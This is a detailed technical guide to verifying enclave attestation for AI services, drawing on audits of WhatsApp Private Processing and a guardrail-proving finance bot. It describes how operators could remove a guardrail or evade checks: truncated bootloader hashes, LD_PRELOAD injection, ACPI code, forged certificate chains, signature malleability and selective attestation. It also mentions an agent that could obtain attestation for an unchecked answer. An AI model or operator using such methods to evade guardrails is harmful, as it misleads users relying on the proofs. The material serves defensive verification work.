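*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists outsiders' inability to rebuild the enclave images as a high-severity issue and describes how a Meta engineer might exploit it. The engineer replaces the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Meta measures and publishes the new image as a normal release. The engineer then looks for malicious startup files whose hash begins with the right 4 bytes, which takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, within reach of an ordinary computer. The enclave starts with those files and still reports the published measurement.

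A reviewer who reads only the source would see the correct bootloader. Meta has since automated its builds and now records the origin of every file in them, which makes such a substitution much harder to hide from colleagues. At the time of the final report, outsiders still couldn't reproduce the complete images.

### What the Nitro registers cover

AWS divides a measurement among several platform configuration registers (PCRs). An image file contains a kernel, a command line with the kernel's settings, and at least two ramdisks, which are archives of files that the enclave unpacks into memory. The first ramdisk holds the startup program and driver, and the rest hold the application. Trail of Bits gives formulas for the three registers that cover code. With ‖ for joining bytes and 0⁴⁸ for 48 zero bytes, they are

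PCR0 = SHA-384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA-384(kernel ‖ command line ‖ all ramdisks)),

PCR1 = SHA-384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA-384(kernel ‖ command line ‖ first ramdisk)),

PCR2 = SHA-384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA-384(remaining ramdisks)).

AWS also offers PCR8, a hash of the certificate that signed the image.

| Register | What it covers | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Kernel, command line and all ramdisks | Moving bytes across the boundary between two neighbouring sections |
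| PCR1 | Kernel, command line and startup files | Editing the application |
| PCR2 | Application | Editing the kernel or startup files |
| PCR8 | Signing certificate | Any edit, if the developer signs the new image with the same certificate |

The gap in PCR0 exists because AWS joins the sections without marking where each one ends, the same flaw that caused the "Pay 10" collision between a request and a response. Somebody could move bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first without changing PCR0, though PCR1 and PCR2 would both change. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommends checking all three registers.

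PCR8 suits a company that wants to recognise its own releases without updating a list each time. It would be a poor choice for the finance bot's users, because the developer could remove the guardrail, sign the new image with the old certificate and get the same PCR8. PCR3 and PCR4 wouldn't reveal the change either, because they identify the AWS role assigned to the host server and the server itself, not the code.

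No PCR covers the image's metadata section, which records the kernel configuration and build tool versions. Anyone could therefore rewrite this section to describe a different build without changing any PCR, so the verifier should take the build recipe from a signed manifest like AEGIS's.

AWS's command for inspecting an image file reads the file differently from the hypervisor, so a maliciously constructed file might yield one set of PCRs on inspection and another when it runs. Trail of Bits recommends computing the expected PCRs by building the image from source, or by starting the image and reading its measurements from the hypervisor. An enclave started in debug mode reports only zeros for its PCRs, so a verifier should never accept zeros as an expected value.

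### Checking the log and updating the pin

Anyone who has read the source and rebuilt the program from it already knows what the program does. The log adds protection against an operator who gives one customer a special version, because every measurement a client accepts must also be visible to everyone else. Xie and colleagues tested their client against a live public log. It accepted the genuine manifest, and refused to pin when the manifest was missing from the log or differed from its entry, or when the log's history had split or gone backwards.

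A dishonest log operator could still consistently show one client a false history from the beginning. The client can't detect this alone and depends on independent monitors who compare the histories they receive.

WhatsApp relies on its log more heavily, since a phone can't practically rebuild a server image. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the app looks up the enclave's measurement in a third party's ledger before it connects. Cloudflare keeps that ledger, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a separate audit of the service. An entry gives outside researchers a chance to find a malicious image eventually and deters anyone who fears discovery, but it doesn't show that an image is safe.

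Hess and colleagues found two flaws that undermined this deterrent. The app didn't check which of Cloudflare's logs an entry came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody watched. Entries also never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old image with a known weakness. The app now accepts only approved logs, and entries for enclave images expire after three weeks.

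Another weakness, which remained open, was that Cloudflare's log did not link each entry to the one before it, so Cloudflare and Meta together could have rewritten past entries. The auditors suggested computing each new log hash from the previous hash and the new entry. Two people who agreed on the latest hash would then know that they agreed on the entire history. The auditors rated the issue as informational because collusion between the two companies was outside the scope of their review.

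Some services let the client check the measurement without rebuilding the image from source. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, publishes its releases through Sigstore, a public service for signing and logging software. Tinfoil's *Simple attestation architecture* describes client software that downloads the signed release record and compares it with the enclave's measurement. This takes the user no effort, but the user must trust that whoever produced the record built the image from the published source.

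A pinned measurement stops matching whenever the operator changes the enclave's code, even to fix a bug. AEGIS limits the disruption by keeping the parts that change most often outside the enclave. A client can avoid reviewing each release by accepting any measurement signed with a key it already trusts, but it then has the same weakness as a client that checks only PCR8.

### Changing the behaviour without changing the measurement

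Even perfect reviewing, rebuilding and pinning cover only what the platform hashed when the enclave started. Two of the high-severity findings about WhatsApp concern inputs that were not included in that hash.

**Settings loaded after measurement.** The platform didn't measure the disk of settings, certificates and log entries that the host server gave each enclave. One file on this disk set environment variables, the named settings that Linux programs read when they start. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load a chosen file of code into a program before the program runs.

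Hess and colleagues describe an engineer who names a malicious code file evil.json and puts it in a folder on the disk meant for log entries. The enclave's startup script copies any file in that folder whose name ends in .json. The engineer then adds a line to the settings file to point LD_PRELOAD at evil.json. The malicious code runs with full privileges and replaces the main service with a copy that leaks users' messages, but the attestation still passes.

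Meta now allows only a fixed list of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The disk is still outside the measurement, but the measured code strictly limits what the disk can do.

When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing its hardware, in a format called ACPI. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs as it starts. The tables weren't part of the memory that the AMD processor measured.

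The auditors wrote a table for an imaginary device, only 176 bytes when compiled, whose startup routine wrote a marker value to a memory address they chose. They then looked inside the virtual machine and found the value there. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could use the same method to take messages or encryption keys from the enclave's memory.

Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash. The measurement includes that hash, so if an attacker changes the tables, the bootloader's check fails, and also changing the expected hash would change the measurement.

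The finance bot's private agent is unmeasured by design. If it could run commands inside the enclave, it might request an attestation document for an answer that the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt files that cannot execute. The measured code has to enforce this restriction, because a file's name doesn't guarantee its contents, as evil.json shows. AI model files can also hide code. WhatsApp's servers originally loaded models in Python's pickle format, which can run such code during loading, and Meta later moved to software that doesn't support pickle models. Even a plain-text prompt could lead an agent to misuse a command-line tool that *f* already provides, so the safest design would also keep the agent's tools away from the guardrail and from the code that requests attestations.

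### Adding evidence from the GPU

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware that the measurement of a CPU enclave doesn't cover. The original WhatsApp system switched on the protected mode of its NVIDIA GPUs but never checked their attestations. Hess and colleagues point out that an engineer could have installed a device that imitated a protected GPU, recorded the data and passed the work to a real GPU in unprotected mode.

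A GPU's attestation report has a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with reference values from NVIDIA. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes using the report to establish that every attached GPU is genuine and runs in its protected mode with memory encryption active. In that mode, the hardware also encrypts the CPU-GPU link and the links among GPUs (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The report doesn't identify the AI model, because NVIDIA's reference values are the same whichever model a customer loads.

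The verifier also needs to know that the GPU report and the CPU's attestation document come from the same machine. Otherwise an operator could pair a genuine CPU document from one machine with a genuine GPU report from another. Patidar and colleagues, who run workloads on computers owned by strangers, put the GPU report and a description of the machine into the user-data field of the Intel CPU's document. That field holds 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of them. Intel's signature then covers both. A program that also has to commit to a request and a response could include their hash in the same combined value.

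WhatsApp's corrected design has the enclave check the GPUs itself before it starts the main service. The phone receives only the CPU's document, but the measurement in it covers the checking code and, for now, NVIDIA's reference values. This is simpler for the phone, but new GPU firmware requires a new enclave image. Meta plans to supply the reference values separately in future.

### Binding the model's weights

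A model's weights can be hundreds of gigabytes, and the enclave normally reads them from disk after the platform has finished measuring. A server could therefore pass every check described so far and still load a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

Tinfoil (2026) addresses this with a tool called Modelwrap, which reduces all the weights to one 32-byte hash. It packs the model files into a read-only disk image and divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks. It hashes every block, packs the hashes into new blocks of 128, hashes those, and repeats until a single root hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. For a 140-gigabyte model, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

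| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34 million |
| Hashes of the weight blocks | 267,000 |
| Hashes of those hashes | 2,090 |
| Next level | 17 |
| Top block, whose hash is the root | 1 |

To check one block of weights, the computer needs only that block and the hash blocks on the path from it to the root, not the other 34 million blocks of weights. Each 4,096-byte block adds a 32-byte hash, so the tree takes up about 0.8% as much space as the weights.

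Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel's command line, which the platform measures. dm-verity, a standard part of the Linux kernel, then checks every block as the AI server reads it. If a block doesn't match, the server gets a read error instead of the altered data. The measurement therefore covers both the expected hash and the code that enforces it, even though the weights arrive later.

A signature over the model files would be weaker if the server checked it only once, because a malicious host could alter the disk between the check and the read. The delay from checking every read seems acceptable. Tinfoil measured loading times about 80% longer on a fast disk, but the weights normally load only once, and the checks don't slow the model after that.

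For a public model, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the root hashes. With private weights, outsiders learn only that the model hasn't changed since the last time they saw that hash. The root hash doesn't cover the server's other settings in either case. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes another hash in the command line that covers the enclave's configuration file. WhatsApp's settings disk originally had no such protection.

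A binding also fails if the program runs regardless of the check's result. When Hess and colleagues altered one of WhatsApp's private files, which include weights and prompts, the checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this, so the service no longer starts when the check fails.

The auditors found a further problem in how Meta hashed these files. It hashed the contents of each file, put the results in alphabetical order of filename and hashed the list, leaving out the names themselves. A folder with one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones would have the hash

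SHA-256(SHA-256(long prompt) ‖ SHA-256(short prompt)).

An engineer could rename the files so that the enclave used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, without changing the hash, as long as the contents stayed in the same alphabetical order. Modelwrap avoids this because its root hash covers the whole disk image, including the filenames. Meta left the issue open, arguing that the private files cannot run code in the enclave. That limits the damage, but the enclave could still use the wrong prompt.

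## Checking an attestation document step by step

To check an answer from the finance bot, a verifier needs the expected register values for the program *f*, AWS's root certificate, the attestation document, and its own copies of the question and the answer.

In the Telegram demonstration, the user requests the document by sending the command %attest%. In the conversation that Jin and colleagues print, the bot returns it as 6,484 characters of base64, which represents binary data as text. The characters decode to 4,861 bytes.

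### What the document contains

AWS specifies nine fields, of which the last three are optional.

| Field | Contents | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the Nitro module that issued the document | AWS |
| timestamp | Time of issue, in milliseconds since 1970 | AWS |
| digest | Hash function behind the registers, always SHA384 | AWS |
| pcrs | The registers that identify the program and its host | AWS |
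| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed this document | AWS |
| cabundle | Certificates that link it to the AWS root | AWS |
| public_key | A key that belongs to the program | Program |
| user_data | Any bytes, here the commitment | Program |
| nonce | A fresh random value | Verifier, through the program |

A more detailed AWS checklist, *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, repeats the 1,024-byte limit in its definition of user_data but tells verifiers to reject anything over 512 bytes. A 32-byte hash satisfies both limits.

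### Decoding the document and fixing the algorithm

AWS writes the document in CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON, and wraps it in a standard signed envelope called COSE_Sign1. The envelope has four parts: a protected header, an unprotected header, the payload and the signature. The demonstration's document begins with these ten bytes, in hexadecimal:

| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 84 | A list of four items follows |
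| 44 | The first item, the protected header, is four bytes long |
| A1 01 38 22 | The header has one entry: algorithm = −35 |
| A0 | The unprotected header is empty |
| 59 12 91 | The payload is 4,753 bytes long |

The payload comes next, then two bytes that announce a 96-byte signature, and the total is exactly 4,861.

In *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, Gonzalez checks these bytes one by one before passing the document to a general CBOR library. This catches cut-off and garbled documents, which the messaging service Signal's own Nitro verification software reports as "Invalid CBOR" or "Invalid COSE_Sign1". If a verifier skipped this step, a forgery would still fail the signature check, but an attacker could send malformed input to the CBOR library. Gonzalez's C sample code makes these checks with `assert`, which many release builds leave out, so a production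 verifier needs ordinary error handling.

The value −35 stands for an elliptic-curve signature on the P-384 curve with the SHA-384 hash. The verifier should reject any other value. If it accepted whatever algorithm was listed in the header, an attacker could choose the weakest one the verifier's library supports. In Tsyrulnikov's March draft of the AIR receipt format, which fixes a different algorithm for the same reason, the error for a mismatch is BAD_ALG.

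### Building the certificate chain

The verifier must then check that the key in the "certificate" field belongs to AWS. The cabundle lists certificates from the root down. Some software, including Java's standard certificate checker, uses the opposite order, so the verifier may have to reverse the list before checking that each certificate's key signed the certificate below it.

The root certificate in the bundle proves nothing, because anyone can create one and put it there. Gonzalez's code skips it and loads AWS's root from a separate file. Trail of Bits advises getting that file from a trusted source and verifying its hash.

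The certificate chain check is the most damaging step to skip. If the verifier skipped it, the bot's developer could create a root and a signing certificate, write a document with the expected registers and a commitment to any answer, and sign it. Every other check would pass. The chain check makes the verifier report an invalid certificate.

*Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* also requires checking what each certificate permits. Every certificate except the last must allow its key to sign other certificates, and the chain below it must not exceed any length limit it states. The last certificate must allow its key to sign data and must not state a chain length limit. Without these checks, a thief who obtained the key for a single document could use it to issue new certificates with much later expiry dates.

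### Checking the dates

Every certificate must be valid at the time of the check. The document's signing certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it, according to Gonzalez. AWS tells verifiers to turn off checking against revocation lists, which name certificates withdrawn early, so the short lifetime is the main limit on how long a stolen key stays useful.

Gonzalez's text lists expiry among the things to check, but his sample code sets an option that turns date checking off. A developer who copied the code unchanged would accept a document of any age, including one signed with a key stolen years after it expired.

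Three hours is still a long time for a chatbot that gives financial advice. Trail of Bits recommends checking the document's timestamp as well as its nonce. Tsyrulnikov gives a rule for the times in receipts that works here too:

now − maximum age ≤ timestamp ≤ now + allowed clock difference.

If the verifier only accepts documents up to five minutes old, it would reject one from an hour ago even though the document's certificate is still valid.

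If an auditor examines the document next month, the certificate will have expired. If the auditor checks the chain as of the document's own timestamp, a backdated document signed with a stolen key would pass. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of when the document existed, such as an entry in a transparency log.

### Verifying the signature

The hypervisor's signature covers more than the payload. The verifier rebuilds this list, encodes it in CBOR and hashes it with SHA-384:

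["Signature1", protected header, empty string, payload].

It then checks the 96-byte signature against that hash, using the P-384 public key from the certificate. If anyone has changed a byte of the registers, the timestamp or the commitment, the result is "Invalid signature".

If a verifier checked the certificates but skipped this step, the developer could take a genuine document from any enclave, keep its certificates, and replace the registers and the commitment. The certificate chain would still be valid because it was unchanged.

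The March version of Tsyrulnikov's AIR decoded a receipt's payload before verifying the signature. The July version forbids this, so that no software interprets unsigned data. A Nitro verifier can't follow that rule completely, because the certificate it needs to check the signature is inside the payload. It can read the two certificate fields first and ignore the rest until it has verified the signature.

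AWS summarizes validation in four steps: decoding the envelope, extracting the document, verifying the certificate chain and verifying the signature. A developer who stops there knows only that AWS issued the document to some enclave, and anyone with an AWS account can run one. The remaining steps depend on the application, so AWS leaves the developers of the service and of the enclave's program to agree on them.

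### Comparing the registers

The verifier compares PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 with its pinned values. A difference means the enclave loaded a different image, perhaps one without the guardrail. Signal's error for a mismatch is "Invalid PCRs". The verifier should also treat a register as mismatched if it is missing or all zeros, which indicates debug mode. Without this comparison, the verifier would accept the ten-line program described earlier, which gets a genuine document for any text.

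In the published demonstration, PCR2 doesn't match its expected value. It begins with 5760ec in the printed conversation, but the expected value Jin and colleagues give on the project page begins with 998908. The most likely explanation is that they rebuilt the image in between, but a verifier that had pinned the project page's value would have to reject the attestation document from the conversation.

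The bot also writes "tee_verified: true" in its reply. This is ordinary chat text, which a developer could send without any enclave.

### Comparing the commitment with the actual answer

If the verifier supplied a nonce, the document must contain the same one. If it doesn't, somebody may be replaying an old document. Tsyrulnikov requires at least 64 bits of randomness and points out that a nonce chosen by the enclave gives no protection against replay. The decoded document on the project page has no nonce, so the user can judge its age only from the timestamp.

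The commitment is in the `user_data` field, which in the demonstration holds the name of a hash method, sha256, and the hash itself. The verifier should require sha256, hash its own copies of the question *x* and the answer *r* (only *r* in the demonstration's shorter form), and compare the result with the signed hash.

Without this comparison, the rest of the procedure places no restriction on the answer. For a document σ, the verifier's decision would be

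accept(σ, *r*) = chain(σ) and dates(σ) and signature(σ) and registers(σ) and nonce(σ).

The answer *r* doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If the verifier accepts σ with the bot's cautious advice, it must also accept σ with "Put all $20,000 into the token." The commitment check adds the only condition that involves the text:

commitment in σ = Hash(*x*, *r*).

The verifier must hash the text that the user actually received. The demonstration returns a copy of the answer next to the document, in a custom_data field that the signature doesn't cover. Jin and colleagues instruct the user to hash this copy. A match shows that the copy is what the enclave committed to, but the developer could send a genuine copy and document alongside a different chat message.

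The two texts differ even in the printed conversation. The reply on screen begins, "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the copy begins, "No. Do not put the whole". A user who hashed the visible reply would probably get a mismatch even without any tampering. According to Jin and colleagues, the agent writes its intended answer as input to an attestation tool before it replies. Here it apparently then wrote the answer again in different words. The commitment covers only the first version, although the guardrail covers both. It would be safer for *f* to hash the finished message just before sending it.

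### Checking a receipt

With receipts, the attestation document holds a signing key in place of the commitment. For an AIR receipt from a Nitro enclave, the verifier does the following:

1. Verify the attestation document as above, including the registers.
2. Take the 32-byte public key from user_data.
3. Check that the receipt names the expected algorithm, and verify its signature with that key.
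4. Hash the attestation document and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. Compare the registers listed in the receipt with those in the document.
5. Hash the request and the response and compare each with its hash in the receipt.
6. Check the nonce, or make sure that the receipt's identifier hasn't appeared before.

If the verifier instead used a key that arrived with the receipt, anyone could generate a key pair and sign false receipts that would pass. Reading the registers only from the receipt would be nearly as bad, because a developer could attest a key for a program without a guardrail, then have its receipts list the registers of the version with the guardrail. If the verifier didn't check the response hash, it would accept any answer, and if it didn't check the request hash, it would accept a genuine answer to someone else's question.

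Services usually request the document when the enclave starts, but its certificate is valid for only three hours, so a client that first connects the next day would find it expired. The service can solve this by regularly requesting a new document for the same key and referring to the new document in later receipts.

Tsyrulnikov requires the verifier to report how much it has established. Checking only the receipt shows that it is well formed and that a certain key signed it. The verifier may claim that the response came from an enclave only if it also checked the attestation document and its link to the receipt. Even then, some fields are only the program's own description of itself. For example, a receipt can list the program's mode as "production", but Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers from treating this as evidence of security.

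### Differences on AMD and Intel

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines, and neither relies on the cloud company's hypervisor for attestation. On AMD chips, a separate on-chip processor measures the virtual machine and signs the attestation report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the AMD procedure, and Tsyrulnikov gives the main rules for Intel.

| Step | AWS Nitro | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
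|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | CBOR envelope, about 5 KB | Fixed-layout report, about 1 KB | Binary "quote" |
| Build the chain | Certificates inside the document, ending at the AWS root | Certificates from AMD's server, chosen by chip and firmware version | Chain to Intel's root |
| Check revocation | Turned off | Required | Required |
| Check firmware | Not in AWS's procedure | Reject versions below a set minimum | Reject outdated or revoked versions |
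| Compare measurements | PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 | One launch measurement | MRTD and up to four runtime registers |
| Read the program's data | Separate fields for data, nonce and key | 64 bytes in all | 64 bytes in all |
| Detect debug mode | Registers are all zeros | Flag in the report | Flag in the quote |

Because this field is so small, a program on AMD or Intel usually hashes the nonce, the commitment and any key together, and the verifier has to recompute the same hash. Asad and colleagues warn that a report with a valid signature but the wrong value in this field may be a replay.

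Checking the firmware version matters because old versions may have known flaws that let an attacker into the protected machine. It isn't a complete defence. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted the secret behind the signing keys on one generation of AMD chips, which let them forge reports for any firmware version.

AIR reuses the Nitro register names for Intel's registers. "pcr2" identifies the application on Nitro but holds a register called RTMR1 on Intel, where the application's measurements are usually in RTMR2 or RTMR3, both of which are optional in AIR. A verifier that applied its Nitro rules to an Intel receipt might therefore never check which application ran, so Tsyrulnikov says the verifier must require the registers that identify the program.

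### Reporting the result

Software that has to decide what to do next needs a more detailed result than "valid" or "invalid". Guan recommends eight states for AEX. The last column lists possible client responses.

| State | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| verified_complete | Every check passed | Show the answer |
| verified_prefix | A signed checkpoint covers the text so far, and the stream is still running | Show the text, but don't act on it |
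| truncated_after_verified_prefix | The stream ended after a checkpoint, without a usable final signature | Keep the verified part and mark it incomplete |
| truncated_without_terminal | Text arrived, but the stream ended without a valid final signature | Discard it and try again |
| request_mismatch | The issuer signed a different request | Reject the answer and look for an intermediary that edits requests |
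| key_unavailable | The client couldn't obtain the right public key | Withhold the answer and try again |
| tampered | A hard failure, such as a bad signature or an output that doesn't match | Reject the answer |
| unattested_or_out_of_scope | The client found no signed object that applies | Reject the answer if the client requires proof |

A verified prefix is genuine but can mislead without the rest of the output. For example, "Put all $20,000 into the token" might continue "only if you can afford to lose it." An agent with access to a bank account should wait for verified_complete before acting on the output.

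The key_unavailable state may only mean that a server is down, so it isn't evidence of tampering. However, an attacker who can block the key download can also cause this state, so the client must never treat it as a pass. The risk is greater on AMD, where the verifier may have to fetch certificates, than on Nitro, where the document includes them.

AEX doesn't require an enclave, so it has no state for an unexpected measurement. A verifier for the finance bot should report an unexpected measurement separately from tampering, because a routine software update changes the measurement too. It should also have a state for a stale document, which the March draft of AIR covers with the error codes TIMESTAMP_STALE and NONCE_MISMATCH.

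How precisely a verifier can report a mismatch also depends on what the program hashed. AEX uses separate commitments for the request and the output, so the client can identify which one changed. With a single Hash(*x*, *r*), the verifier can detect only that the pair doesn't match.

### When the proof is missing

An answer may arrive without an attestation document because the service never offered proofs, the developer ran the agent outside the enclave, or a router deleted a valid document on the way. The client receives the same plain text in each case, so it cannot identify the cause from the answer.

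Before it sends the question, the client should therefore store a rule that this service must supply a proof, and it should treat an answer without one as a failure. An attacker who deletes the proof can then block the answer but cannot get an unverified answer accepted.

AEX's option to mark attestation as required can also help a little because, as Guan notes, a service can sign an error just as it signs an answer. The signature would show that the refusal came from the issuer. Without it, anyone on the path could have sent the error.

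The client should not automatically retry a failed request without asking for attestation, because an attacker could then avoid the check by making the first attempt fail. It should also reject a weaker proof than the one it expects, such as a commitment that covers only the answer or a receipt without the nonce it sent. Its stored rule should therefore list the required registers, the form of the commitment and whether a nonce is necessary.

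Such a rule is hard to apply to the Telegram bot, which supplies a document only when the user asks or the agent considers the question important enough. Most replies arrive without one, so a missing document doesn't look suspicious. A dishonest developer could attest the harmless answers and blame a temporary fault when someone requests proof of a harmful one. The user's best defence is to request the document every time before acting on advice, and to treat any excuse as a failed check.

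### What each change looks like to the user

The table assumes a client that requires proof and hashes the request and the response separately.

| Change made | Check that fails | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off or garble the document | Decoding | Invalid document |
| Name a different algorithm | Algorithm | Invalid document |
| Sign with a homemade root | Certificate chain | Invalid certificate |
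| Send last week's document | Dates | Expired proof |
| Insert the expected registers into a genuine document | Signature | Tampered |
| Remove the guardrail before loading the program | Registers | Unexpected program |
| Replay a document from two minutes ago | Nonce | Stale proof |
| Rewrite the question on its way to the enclave | Request hash | Request mismatch |
| Rewrite the answer on its way back | Response hash | Tampered |
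| Sign a receipt with a key that no enclave attested | Receipt signature | Tampered |
| Cut off the end of a streamed answer | Final signature | Incomplete answer |
| Delete the proof | Client's rule that a proof must be present | Unattested, answer withheld |

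## Testing the verifier with deliberate changes

A verifier that is missing a check still accepts genuine answers, so its developer may never notice that it would also accept forged ones. The developer can test for this by altering an answer, a document or a program and seeing whether the verifier rejects it.

### The Proof-of-Guardrail trials

Jin and colleagues tried three kinds of change on their AWS implementation.

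| Change | Result of verification | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement doesn't match | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the attestation document | Signature is invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Commitment doesn't match | 100 of 100 |

The guardrail test probably has fewer trials because each one requires building and starting a new enclave image.

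A perfect score in a small number of trials is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If a verifier misses a fraction π of all changes, the chance that it detects *k* changes in a row is (1 − π)ᵏ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, analyse the same problem in small drug trials where no patient suffers a side effect. Their upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of π for which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

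π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

The limit is about 3% for 100 trials and about 26% for 10, so the ten guardrail trials alone don't rule out a verifier that misses one altered guardrail in four. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a miss.

The main assurance comes from the cryptography. A random change to a response leaves its SHA-256 hash the same about once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a rate too small for any experiment to measure. The trials test whether the software computes the hash, compares it with the right field and stops when the two differ. The first few trials provide most of that information, because later ones mostly run the same lines of code.

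The 3% figure also applies only to changes like those in the trials. All three kinds in the table are changes the design is meant to catch, but an attacker would choose changes that are likely to work.

A verifier that rejected everything would pass every tampering test, so each test needs a matching case with nothing altered. This matters most for the measurement, because rebuilding an image can change its measurement even when the source is the same. A mismatch after an edit shows that the verifier detected the edit only if the unedited source still builds to the expected value. Jin and colleagues report results only for altered code.

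Jin and colleagues also made all ten of their edits in the guardrail, which is part of the application and so affects PCR2. On the project page, they tell users to compare only PCR2. A user who did this would detect an edited guardrail but not an edited kernel, which changes PCR0 and PCR1.

### Testing every byte

The random-byte test may not have changed any of the bytes that hold headers and lengths. The document in the published demonstration has 4,861 bytes, of which 4,753 are the signed payload, 96 are the signature and 12 are headers and lengths. If the test documents were similar, about 98 of the 100 changes fell in the payload and two in the signature. The chance that any of them fell in the headers or lengths is only about 22%.

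One of those 12 bytes is A0, which encodes an empty unprotected header that the signature doesn't cover. Changing A0 to 80 turns the empty header into an empty list. A strict decoder rejects the document, but a lenient one that skips the field would accept it because the payload and signature are intact. In 100 random trials, the chance of picking that byte at least once is about 2%.

A developer can avoid this sampling problem by testing every byte. Jin and colleagues measured 5.1 milliseconds for one verification. At that speed, testing one change to each byte of the document would take 25 seconds, and testing all 255 wrong values for every byte would take less than two hours.

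### Changes that leave the signature valid

Even with a strict decoder, a verifier may not detect every changed byte. AWS signs its documents with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that allows a second valid signature on the same message, so a verifier can accept a document whose signature bytes have changed.

An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. Let *z* be the hash of the message, *Q* the signer's public key, *G* a fixed point on the curve and *n* the order of *G*, a fixed prime number. The verifier computes the point

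*P* = (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*,

doing the divisions modulo *n*, and accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of *P* matches *r*. Replacing *s* with *n* − *s* reverses the sign of both fractions, because *n* − *s* is the same as −*s* modulo *n*. The result is −*P*, the mirror image of *P* across the horizontal axis. Both points have the same horizontal coordinate, so (*r*, *n* − *s*) is also valid. Anyone who has seen the original signature can compute the new one without the private key.

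*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) describes three ways to alter signed data without invalidating the signature: changing the signature value, editing a part that the signature doesn't cover, and writing the same content in a different encoding. Its subject is Git, the system that most programmers use to track versions of their code. Both GitHub and Git's own strict local check accepted signatures altered by the *n* − *s* method. The same three methods apply to a Nitro document:

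| Part | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | *r*, *s* | *r*, *n* − *s* |
| Unprotected header | A0 (empty) | A1 04 41 00 (one added entry) |
| Length of the payload | 59 12 91 | 5A 00 00 12 91 (same number, written with more bytes) |

None of these changes lets an attacker alter the registers, the timestamp or the commitment, so the finance bot's user would still get a correct result. The verifier detects any change to the signed content.

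A decoder that requires the exact opening bytes, as Gonzalez's does, rejects the altered header and length. To exclude the second signature, a verifier can accept only the smaller of the two values of *s*. This rule only settles which of two equivalent forms is allowed. As *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (2026) points out, it doesn't strengthen the cryptography. Unless the signer always produces the smaller value, the verifier would reject about half of all genuine documents.

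### Why a document's hash is a poor identifier

The second signature is a problem when software identifies a document by a hash of the whole document, including its signature. Suppose the user's client stores the hash of every document it has accepted, to prevent replays. The bot's developer replaces *s* with *n* − *s* in an old document and sends it again with the old answer. The signature is valid and the hash is new, so the client accepts the replay. *Demystifying and Detecting Cryptographic Defects in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2024) describes this flaw in blockchain programs that store the hashes of used signatures.

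Bitcoin had a related problem because, as *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox* (2014) explains, the hash that identified a payment also covered its signature data. Somebody could re-encode the signature, which changed the payment's identifier but left the payment valid. According to *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, the eventual fix was to leave the signature data out of the identifier.

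The same remedy works for attestation documents. The verifier already computes a SHA-384 hash of the protected header and the payload to check the signature. That hash stays the same under all three alterations in the table, so it makes a good identifier. A nonce is better for preventing replays, though, because the client then doesn't need a list of every document it has seen.

Tsyrulnikov's AIR receipts contain a hash of the attestation document, so a verifier can make the opposite error and reject a genuine receipt. Anyone on the path could cause this by replacing *s* with *n* − *s* in the document, changing its hash. This gives an attacker little extra power, since they could block the answer anyway, but it would produce a false report of tampering. An auditor who searched a transparency log for a document's full hash could also miss a document that is in the log.

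### Documents from debug mode

Cantina's *Coinbase* is a security review of nitro-validator, code from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that checks Nitro documents on a blockchain. It lists 20 findings, one of medium severity and the rest low or informational. Several are issues that a test suite can miss.

One low-severity finding was that Coinbase's code accepted attestation documents produced in debug mode. The registers in these documents are all zeros, and AWS warns that such documents can't be used for attestation, but the code checked the length of each register and not its contents.

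Coinbase's documentation told application developers to compare the registers with the values they trust. That comparison would reject the zeros, but a developer who checked only that the registers were present would accept them. Cantina suggested either rejecting zeros in the code or warning developers about them. Coinbase added the warning, so each application still needs its own test. The tester starts the approved image in debug mode, requests a document with the right nonce and commitment, and confirms that the application rejects it. The test is worth repeating with the expected registers left blank in the application's settings, in case the software fills blank values with zeros.

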